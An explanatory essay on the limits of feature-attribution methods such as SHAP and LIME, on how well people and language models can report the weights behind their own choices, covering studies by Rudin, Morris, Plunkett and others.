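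A buyer who read these numbers as weights would expect a safe but expensive offer to keep half its score. In fact, removing either attribute lowers the output by the full 1. Other programs get the same two numbers from SHAP but respond differently when one attribute is removed:

| How the program works | SHAP value for cheapness | SHAP value for safety | Fall in output if one attribute is removed |
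|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 only if the offer is cheap and safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Outputs 1 if the offer is cheap, safe or both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Adds 0.5 for cheapness and 0.5 for safety | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first program, the effects of removing each attribute add up to 2, but the output is only 1. SHAP's shares must add up to the output, so they can't also equal the removal effects. The shares of 0.5 each are calculated correctly and divide the credit reasonably, but they are misleading as an answer to "would you have accepted this if it had cost more?"

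LIME's weights for the first program depend on the size of the neighbourhood. If all four combinations of cheap and safe count equally, the best weighted sum is −0.25 + 0.5 × cheap + 0.5 × safe. If the neighbourhood is so small that the offer with neither attribute hardly counts, the weights approach 1 and 1, which correctly predict the effect of removing either attribute.

The values SHAP assigns to features depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a cheap but unsafe offer, safety gets 1 and cheapness gets 0. Those values are right for a buyer who asks why the program preferred this offer to the cheap, unsafe one.

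The developer also has to decide what it means for an attribute to be absent. Suppose a network scores flats only on quiet, in a city where the floor a flat is on determines how quiet it is. If SHAP changes the floor and leaves the noise level alone, the floor gets no credit, but the network has to score flats that don't exist. If SHAP instead averages over real flats on the same floor, knowing the floor reveals how quiet the flat is, so the floor gets half the credit even though the network never uses it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two versions agree only when the attributes are independent. They conclude that no such method is free of assumptions and recommend that researchers publish these choices alongside the numbers.

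### What the shares reveal about similar cases

Users often want to know what would happen if an attribute changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the shares may not help them. The theorem covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline, and *linear*, meaning that the method treats each attribute separately whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of the attributes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case in question.

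Suppose, for example, that a network looks only at rent, and gives 0.8 to a flat at €1,200 and 0.3 to the baseline flat at €2,000. Because rent is the only attribute, completeness requires its share to be 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5. The score might keep rising as rent falls below €1,200, or it might peak at €1,250 and then fall, because very cheap advertisements are often fraudulent. Lowering the rent to €1,150 would raise the score in the first case and reduce it in the second, but rent's share is +0.5 in both.

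The theorem makes two further assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about, as the €2,000 flat does. The model must also come from a class, such as ordinary neural networks, that can combine any behaviour near the case with many different behaviours further away. A weighted sum can't do this because its slope is the same everywhere, so its shares do show what a small change would do.

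Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the shares can guarantee better results than guessing. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in an attribute raises or lowers the output. The user's guaranteed chances of recognising a rise and of recognising a fall can't add up to more than 1, which a coin toss achieves. This limit concerns the worst case, so the shares could still be a good guide to most of the networks that people train.

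Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether the shares showed if the output was sensitive to an attribute, and which way to change the attribute to raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the model's slope near the case did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

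Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly instead. Four runs are enough to show everything the purchasing program does. For a model with ten continuous attributes, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms. This calculation assumes a known limit on how quickly the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

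*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what someone who can't run a model can learn from an explanation of its output. An example is a refused borrower who knows only the type of model the lender uses, the output and the explanation. The paper calls an explanation *informative* if it makes the set of models that could be in use less complex, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative if the borrower knows only that the model is a decision tree, because a tree with enough branches can have the same SHAP values for this borrower and give almost any output for other applicants. They are informative if the borrower also knows that the tree is shallow.

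A company could make its explanations more useful by disclosing a limit on its model's complexity, or by guaranteeing that an explanation holds for a range of similar cases. Günther and colleagues doubt that explanations without such additions are adequate under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. They also note that a dishonest provider can manipulate many of these explanation methods to produce an innocent-looking summary.

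### The case for using a readable model from the start

Before these theorems appeared, Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* against fitting summaries to opaque models in areas such as criminal justice and medicine. Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a given case is among the other 10%.

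Even a summary that predicts every output of a model may rely on attributes the model doesn't use. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found a weight on race and claimed that the scores depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the weight may have come from fitting a straight line to a curve. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a summary could use race to predict the scores of a program that doesn't take race as an input.

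Rudin proposes letting a readable model make the decision instead. In data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses over 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the items, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error. A judge can check the three rules by hand and see that they ignore how serious the current charge is. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

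This proposal depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why they often are. When outcomes are noisy, as with crime or loan defaults, many different models predict about equally well, and a large enough set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Rudin grants that complex neural networks dominate work with images and language, where the right answer is usually not a matter of chance. Rudin also counts short decision trees and sums of curves as simple, so a different readable model might have matched the Swiss train travellers' choices better than the weighted sum did.

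An explanation of a single decision can be correct without fully describing the program, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong here. For example, "The program accepted this offer because it was cheap and safe, and would have rejected it if it had not been both" can be entirely correct even if the program has a thousand rules for other offers.

Summaries can also be useful without being faithful. LIME gave Ribeiro and colleagues good reason to suspect that their program relied on the word "Posting", and a developer can test that suspicion by deleting the word and rerunning the program. Rudin accepts that such methods produce useful statistics about a model's predictions and would prefer to call them "summaries" or "trends". But a trend across many applicants doesn't explain why a particular borrower was refused.

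### Equally accurate models with different weights

Readable models have another problem. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several models that predict loan defaults, using data from the credit-scoring company FICO. They measured how much a model relied on an attribute by scrambling the attribute's values across applicants and recording how much the model's error grew. A reliance of 1.23 means the error grew by 23%, and 1.00 means it didn't change.

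| Model | Accuracy | Reliance on an outside risk score | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on use of revolving credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The accuracies varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so there is little reason in these data to prefer one model to another. Yet logistic regression and the additive risk model, both simple enough for a person to read, treated revolving credit differently. Logistic regression relied on it more than on either of the other two attributes, while the additive risk model didn't rely on it at all.

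If a lender uses logistic regression, heavy use of revolving credit may be the actual reason it refused someone. A lender using the additive model would have to give a different reason, and both could be describing their own decisions accurately. But neither could claim that its weights show what makes people default, and the weights don't explain why the lender chose that model. Rudin and colleagues see the freedom to choose between models as an advantage, because users can pick one that is fairer or agrees better with expert knowledge.

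*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the single best small decision tree with a set of at least 10,000 nearly as good ones. It measures how closely their rankings of the attributes agree using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On a diabetes dataset, τ was 0.71, but on one called "bank" it was −0.22. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised τ for "bank" to 0.64. Someone who wants to know which attributes matter in the data should therefore look at many good models.

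Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that correlated attributes make some of this disagreement unavoidable. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio are so closely correlated that a lender's program relies more on income after one training run and more on the ratio after another. A ranking that stays the same when the lender retrains the program will be wrong about one of the two models, so the only way to have a stable ranking without this error is to leave the two attributes unranked. The proof, which they also checked by computer, assumes only that training can produce models that rank the two attributes in opposite orders.

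Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. They recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and produces a tie when two attributes are interchangeable. The average summarises well what training tends to produce, but a single model refused the applicant, and that model may have relied almost entirely on income. If so, a tie between income and debt would be the wrong explanation of the refusal.

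### A correct account of the model and a wrong one of the world

Researchers also use these summaries to learn about whatever the model predicts. A company might train a network on thousands of tenants' choices, explain its predictions with SHAP and conclude from this what tenants care about. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if the network predicts perfectly and the explanation is completely faithful to it.

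They distinguish between two tests, one that compares the network's predictions with what tenants chose and one that compares the explanation with the network. Neither test examines how tenants choose, so better results on either can't show that the network and the tenants work in the same way. For example, the network could predict choices from the floor a flat is on, while tenants choose by listening for traffic.

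Rudin's 2018 paper describes a neural network that read X-rays and had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. An explanation that named this word would be faithful to the network and would help a hospital find the fault, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about how the disease develops.

Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, provided it also has some outside support. The company could change the noise level while keeping the floor the same and see whether tenants' choices change. The evidence would then come from that experiment, and the network would only have suggested running it.

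### Language models built for faithful attribution

Rudin's demand for readable models is hardest to meet for language, where large neural networks have no simple rival. The model that Madsen and colleagues trained on text with hidden words, called Steerling-8B, is an attempt to meet it. It has about eight billion parameters. Just before its output, the model passes its internal state through a layer of labelled concepts, such as "tourism" or "formal tone". The score ℓ for a possible word y is then a sum:

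ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the part of the score that no concept accounts for. The contributions are exact because the model uses this sum to produce its output. A developer can therefore reduce a concept's contribution and see the predicted change. To train the layer, the team created a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words).

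The drop in performance was modest. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models trained with different amounts of computing power, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. With larger training runs, the models also recognised concepts better, and more of each prediction passed through those concepts. These are the developers' own measures of interpretability, and they don't show whether people understand the model better.

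As with the self-driving car, the exact sum covers only the last step, and nobody can read how the rest of the network computes each concept's activity. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. The model can also retrieve training texts that resemble an output, but the researchers don't claim that those texts caused it.

Steerling-8B shows which words in a prompt mattered by replacing each one with a blank and measuring how much the output score changes. Unlike SHAP, this method doesn't require the effects to add up to the output. On the program that accepts only offers that are both cheap and safe, it would give each attribute a 1, correctly showing that both were necessary. On the program that accepts offers with either attribute, it would give each a 0, because removing one leaves the other, which is enough for acceptance.

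## Do people know which weights guide their own choices?

A developer who has fitted weights to a tenant's choices can't check them directly. The easiest check is to ask the tenant whether the weights look right, but its value depends on how well people know what drives their own choices. If the tenant rejects the weights, either the weights or the tenant could be wrong, and if the tenant accepts them, it may only be because they are flattering.

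### Judges who divided 100 points

Hoffman asked his judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information they had used, according to how much each had mattered. He compared these points with the relative weights he had calculated from their ratings. Judges were usually confident in how they divided the points, including those who thought their method was too complex for a weighted sum.

Hoffman reported results for two people who had judged intelligence from nine items. The points one judge assigned to the items closely matched the relative weights, but a weighted sum left nearly 18% of the consistent variation in that judge's ratings unexplained. The other judge's points were well off on three items, even though a weighted sum reproduced that judge's ratings almost perfectly. A developer therefore can't assume that people will recognise their weights just because the weights predict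 their choices well.

Psychologist D was Hoffman's name for the judge who had described looking for patterns in sociability scores. A plain weighted sum predicted D's ratings at least as well as those patterns did. D also gave both pairs of scores in the patterns more points than their relative weights justified. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that generalising from one person was perhaps reckless.

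In a larger study, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) found a similar pattern among general practitioners. Harries asked them how likely they would be to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients. Each patient's description had 12 or 13 items, but on average only four of them influenced a doctor's decisions. The doctors' reported weights matched the fitted ones moderately well, though the doctors tended to overrate certain items. Harries considered whether the doctors knew their real weights but couldn't state them, and whether the mismatch came from using a linear model, but the evidence supported neither explanation.

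In one of Harries's experiments, 30 doctors saw a piece of information about a patient only if they chose to reveal it. The weights they reported matched what they looked up more closely than what affected their decisions. A doctor may remember checking whether a patient smokes and conclude that smoking mattered, even if the answer did not affect the decision. The doctors' reported weights also agreed with one another more than the weights fitted to their decisions did, as we would expect if the doctors were partly describing a shared ideal of good practice.

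### Reasons for choices people never made

In "Telling more than we can know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. They proposed that people asked for a reason work out what would plausibly lead to such a choice, much as a stranger would. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned position as a reason.

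In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues found an effect now known as *choice blindness*. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected face and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants usually didn't notice, and explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had.

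These explanations can't have come from the process that produced the choice, because the participants had chosen the other face. A fluent and sincere explanation is therefore weak evidence that a person knows why they chose something. But the experiment doesn't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons when nobody has swapped the photographs.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) object to much of the older research on whether people know their weights. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s generally assumed that everyone computes a full weighted sum, and most of their studies used small groups of students. Suppose a tenant chooses between flats by counting the attributes on which each is better. The tenant will truthfully report giving the attributes equal weight, but a researcher who assumes a weighted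 sum of the exact scores may fit unequal weights and mark the report as wrong.

### One hundred choices between homes

Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 participants to test self-knowledge without that assumption. In the first two, each participant made 100 choices between hypothetical rental homes. A table described the homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third study used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't mention that they would have to report it later.

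Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read about three shortcuts and reported how far they had used each one:

- choosing by a single attribute;
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered;
- noting which option was better on each attribute, but not by how much.

The shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including the full weighted sum, which uses no shortcuts. Morris and colleagues estimated each person's method and weights from the 100 choices and compared these estimates with the person's report.

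| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Counting only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Share who named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

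The correlations for homes were much higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three of them predicted 0.80, and nobody guessed higher.

Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve. About half the participants in the home studies chose by a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. Someone who looks only at size gets a perfect correlation by reporting that size matters and giving the other eight attributes zero weight. But the averages fell only slightly when the researchers excluded the single-attribute participants.

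A high correlation can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.8 on size, 0.4 on the kitchen and zero on the other seven attributes, and the participant reports 0.4 on size and 0.8 on the kitchen. The participant is wrong about what mattered most, but the correlation is still 0.75 because the report is right about the seven attributes that didn't matter. The row for the three heaviest attributes removes most of this advantage. In that row, the correlation stays high for homes but falls to 0.42 for films, so a viewer's report is a much less reliable guide to which of the main attributes mattered most. This may be because good plots and good dialogue tend to occur in the same films, which would also make the fitted weights less certain.

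People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% of participants identified the whole method correctly, though this is well above the one in six expected from guessing. The decision scientists predicted this result almost exactly, at 36%. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the fitting, which didn't always identify the right shortcuts even for simulated choosers.

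Only about 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. For the rest, a list of finely graded weights would misdescribe how they chose, even if it correctly identified what they cared about. If a tenant says that fitted weights look right, that is better evidence of which attributes mattered than of whether the tenant weighed them against each other.

### Introspection or a good guess

An accurate report could still come from inference. Morris and colleagues compare hearing a song in your head with noticing that you are humming and concluding that a song must be in your head. A tenant who remembers renting three quiet flats could likewise infer that they care about quiet without directly knowing how they made those choices.

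To test this, the researchers recruited observers and paired each one with an earlier participant. The observer saw all 100 of that person's choices and pressed the same buttons, then reported how the person had chosen. Observers earned more money for more accurate reports, while the original participants had no such incentive.

The observers did fairly well with homes, where their reports had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the fitted weights, compared with 0.80 for the participants who had made the choices. For films, the correlations were about 0.32 for the observers and 0.57 for the participants. The participants were also better at naming the method. Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain themselves much as a stranger would doesn't predict these differences.

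The participants may have had other private information, such as memories of past flats or theories about their own tastes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age, race and other characteristics. The researchers suggest a more direct test: change how people choose with a subtle visual cue and see whether they report the change. If they did, this would be good evidence that the report was grounded, meaning that it had the same cause as the choice.

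Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted it. People's ratings of their own insight didn't predict it either. A developer therefore can't identify which users' corrections to trust by asking users how well they know themselves.

### Influences missing from the table

The results are compatible with the stockings experiment, because the two studies concerned different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked about nine attributes that they had listed in a table. The shoppers would have had to think of position themselves, and few people would consider it a reason to buy stockings. Morris and colleagues also excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side more than 80% of the time. This was a sensible way to remove inattentive participants, but it would also have removed the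 people most influenced by position.

Tables make it unusually easy to notice what you are weighing. A tenant who visits a flat may respond to its smell or the letting agent's manner without thinking of either as an attribute. Morris and colleagues also point out that people may be unaware of their social biases or unwilling to admit them. For example, a landlord who rejects applicants because of their accents might believe and report that only income mattered.

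The researchers consider their figures a lower bound, since any error in the fitted models would make accurate people look less accurate. That is reasonable for random errors in this experiment, where the table contained everything participants knew about the homes. Outside the laboratory, if income is correlated with accent and accent isn't on the list, the fitted weights may attribute accent's influence to income, as the landlord did.

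### Different answers on different days

We have assumed that each person has one set of weights to know. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each in two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order.

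The researchers analysed 52 people in the larger of their two studies. When one patient was clearly the better candidate, participants gave their usual answer over 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they gave a different answer from their usual one 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

A person's answers can also change when their weights are constant. In the Bradley–Terry model, the tenant choosing between flats A and B would take A nearly half the time. Boerstler and colleagues did find that people changed their answers most when the patients' fitted totals were close.

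They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. A simulated person who followed a fixed list of rules reached only 89%, because 60 choices aren't enough to identify the rules exactly. Boerstler and colleagues see the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated person never made a mistake, so the comparison can't distinguish changing weights from constant weights with occasional slips.

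*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, offers some evidence of real change. It followed 404 people through three to five sessions in which each patient was described by eight features. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The models fitted to a person's sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random slips alone wouldn't cause this unless people also became more careless.

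The most consistent participants relied more and more on their most important feature. They may have become tired and started taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what they really thought. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and adopt the new weights in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the choices alone don't show which it was.

After the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those who relied on few features still said that several had mattered, so the most consistent people gave ratings furthest from their fitted weights. The statistical evidence for this difference was borderline, and the difference didn't appear when people ranked the features. Still, Psychologist D and Harries's doctors also overrated information that had little effect. The single-attribute choosers in Morris and colleagues' studies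 mostly knew they were using only one attribute, perhaps because the researchers asked them directly. People may also be more willing to admit ignoring a kitchen than ignoring a patient's children.

### Weights that change during the conversation

Asking people about their weights can change those weights. In the 20 interviews about kidney allocation in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four people changed their minds while explaining their reasoning about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that a patient's weekly working hours shouldn't matter, then began to count them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Another six weren't confident in their judgments, and some said that more information might change their minds.

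Many interviewees said that giving each feature a weight best described their approach, but they could give only relative weights, not exact numbers. They may still know their own priorities, since a weight means little without the scale of its feature. A developer who asks for weights should therefore state the range of each feature, or ask about trade-offs, such as how many years on the waiting list would make up for five fewer years of life gained.

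Some interviewees described rules that no fixed list of weights could express. One gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways. Another cared whether a patient had children but not how many. If these people rejected a list of fitted weights, they might be right.

Interviewees also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Davidson's distinction between the reason someone judges best and the reason that moves them applies here. A person who changes the weight on waiting time from 0.2 to 0.4 may be correcting the model or describing how they would like to decide. A developer who wants to predict the person's choices should test the revised weight against new choices. If the software is meant to help the person choose better, the weight they would like to use may be more useful.

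### Conflicting priorities in one person

A person may also have several priorities and no settled way to trade them off. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model such a person by adding up the evidence for each option separately. In the choice between flats A and B, quiet and the commute give B 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.23, while cheapness gives A 0.20. The total evidence is 0.43, and B leads by 0.03.

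Suppose two other flats are identical except that one is slightly quieter, which is worth 0.03. The quieter flat also leads by 0.03, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it the same probability as B. But the total evidence is only 0.03. Flanigan and Si call a choice *indifferent* when the total evidence is below a threshold, and *conflicted* when the total is above it but the lead is too small a fraction of the total. With thresholds of 0.1 for the total and one fifth for the fraction, the tenant is indifferent between the two similar flats and conflicted between A and B.

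A tenant who is torn between flats A and B but has to choose might pick at random or use a simple rule, such as taking the cheaper flat. An observer could mistake that rule for a strong preference for saving money. If the tenant then says "I was torn", that account is more accurate than the fitted weights.

Some priorities can't be seen in a single choice. Several people interviewed about kidney allocation worried that favouring patients with children would be unfair to those without. Someone with this concern might want childless patients to receive a reasonable share of all kidneys. Whether this priority favours patient A or patient B depends on who receives the other kidneys, which a question about two patients doesn't mention. Flanigan and Si show that such comparisons can't reveal the most strongly interdependent priorities, even to an observer who suspects they exist. A person could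 therefore truthfully report caring about fair shares while the fitted weights showed no sign of it.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people for their priorities directly and using the answers to interpret their choices. In their simulations, letting people answer "can't decide" considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately, because each such answer showed that the evidence was either weak or nearly balanced.

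## Can a language model report weights it was trained to follow?

When people describe their own priorities, psychologists can check the answer only against weights estimated from choices. With a language model, researchers can pick the weights first, train the model to follow them and then ask it what they are.

### Why researchers plant random weights

A model trained on millions of property advertisements can give a convincing account of why it chose a flat without having access to how it chose. It can cite more space and a quieter street as its reasons because most buyers want them. If the model does tend to choose spacious, quiet flats, the account will be accurate, but that won't show that the model has access to its own weights.

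Plunkett and colleagues drew every weight for their 100 invented characters at random between −100 and +100. One character, Macbeth, buys flats and is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so a model that reports an ordinary buyer's preferences should do no better than chance.

Planted weights also avoid some of the problems with weights fitted to people's choices, because Macbeth's example choices come from a weighted sum and no attribute is missing from the list.

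### What GPT-4o reported about Macbeth

Each character makes one type of purchase, such as flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor, choosing between two options that always differ on five numerical attributes. A training example describes both options and gives the character's choice, but not the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character, 5,000 in all. They then gave each model 50 new pairs per character and fitted weights to its answers. The fitted weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

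To get the reports, the researchers showed the model another pair of flats in a fresh conversation without its earlier choices, so it couldn't infer its weights from them. They asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute in its decision, on a scale from −100 to 100, and told it not to state the decision. They asked ten times for each character and averaged the answers. The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the fitted weights for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

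The researchers compared the reports with the fitted weights because the models hadn't learned the planted ones perfectly. If a model still slightly preferred large flats, an accurate report should reflect that. But the model could then guess that part of the answer using common sense. To measure how much this helped, the researchers asked the original models, without the training, the same questions. Their answers correlated with the trained models' fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains very little of the result.

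The reports were still rough. If reported and fitted weights both followed normal distributions centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the reports gave the right direction, such as whether the model prefers high or low ceilings for Macbeth, about 68% of the time.

### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights more accurately. They call this *introspection training*, though they don't assume that the models introspect. They used the same questions as before, with the planted weights of 50 characters as the correct answers. They tested the models on the other 50 characters, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results.

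The researchers chose the planted weights as the correct answers, even though the weights fitted to the models' choices would have described those choices better. The two sets probably differ because the models kept some common-sense preferences. Training on the fitted weights might therefore have taught the models to shift their answers towards common sense, which would have raised their scores without improving their knowledge of themselves.

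A third experiment tested whether the models could report weights they had not been trained to follow. The researchers used 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Each model made 100 choices for each character, and the researchers fitted weights to those choices. They then compared the weights the models reported with the fitted weights, before and after introspection training.

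| Correlation of reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weights | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weights not planted | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models come close to the correlation of 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. But Morris and colleagues averaged a separate correlation for each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the characters' attributes into one correlation.

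The improvement on new characters shows that the models learned more than 50 lists of numbers. The results for weights that weren't planted are harder to interpret because, unlike the planted weights, they can be guessed using common sense. A model might assume that a poor man like Valjean would buy cheap cereal, and use that assumption both to choose a cereal and to report a high weight on price. Introspection training may also have taught the models to use the −100 to 100 scale better, which would improve their reports about any character.

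*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that, on one test, a model's descriptions of itself became more accurate after further training. But the training had also made the model more typical, so the average behaviour of other models became a better guide to what it did. Only the improvement beyond that can count as self-knowledge. The paper also found that training models to predict their own answers hardly helped them describe their general tendencies, with scores rising from 0.18 to 0.19 for a Llama model and from 0.13 to 0.20 for a Qwen model.

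### How an accurate report can bypass the weights

A report about Macbeth can be accurate without being grounded in how the model chooses flats. The model might have learned a separate fact from the training examples, such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which it retrieves when asked.

Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem *causal bypassing* in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An experimenter changes a model's internal state, and the change leads to an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through that state. They compare it to a person who has read *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and correctly says that they used the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). This person may only be repeating what the book says about people in general. Their report would be grounded only if they had noticed themselves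 using the heuristic.

Introspection training doesn't settle whether the models' reports are grounded. It improved reports about characters whose weights it didn't include, so the models must already have had that information. But they may have stored it as a description that the training made easier to retrieve. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

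The difference between a grounded report and a stored description matters most in situations unlike the training examples. Suppose a prompt adds that Macbeth now has a newborn baby, and the model starts to choose quieter flats for him. A grounded report would also give quiet a higher weight, but a stored description of Macbeth might stay the same. Morris and Plunkett argue that training can't supply a stored description for every situation, but that a model that could read its own decision process might describe it correctly even in new situations.

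Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the "most carefully controlled positive result" in this field, but they agree that the models may be retrieving stored facts. They also point out that anyone with enough of a model's choices can estimate its weights from outside. Belinda Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, counts a model as introspective only if it explains itself better than another model could with the same resources. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment can't show such an advantage over an outsider who has the choices, because the researchers check the reports against weights they estimated by regression on those same choices. Self-reports would be more useful where choices are rare or expensive to collect.

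Li also wants a model's behaviour to depend on its self-reports, as well as the reverse. If a developer trains a model to say that it ignores a user's suggested answer, it should start to ignore such suggestions. The equivalent test for Macbeth would be to train the model to report a preference for high ceilings and see whether it begins to choose them.

Morris and Plunkett originally thought that an earlier experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had ruled out causal bypassing. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the internal state of the language model Claude, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Capital letters have nothing to do with injected thoughts, so it seemed that the pattern could lead to the answer "yes" only if Claude detected the change. A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post objected that the pattern might incline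 a model to bring up capital letters, and that answering "yes" would give it a chance to do so. Lindsey then changed the question so that Claude could also talk about a concept of its choice after answering "no", and got similar results.

Singh and colleagues tested another explanation, that models react to anything unusual. They left the model's internal state unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought anyway. When the researchers added prompt manipulation as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from a change to their internal state. Their reports are connected to what is happening to them, but a report of an injected thought doesn't show that one was injected.

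### Accurate choices come before accurate reports

GPT-4o's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are not public, so outside researchers can't trace where its reports come from. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), using open Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They left the original parameters fixed and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters in each layer of the network. As before, the experiment used 100 characters, each with five random weights. One character, for example, was Gregor Samsa, who buys washing machines. The training examples contained only the characters' choices.

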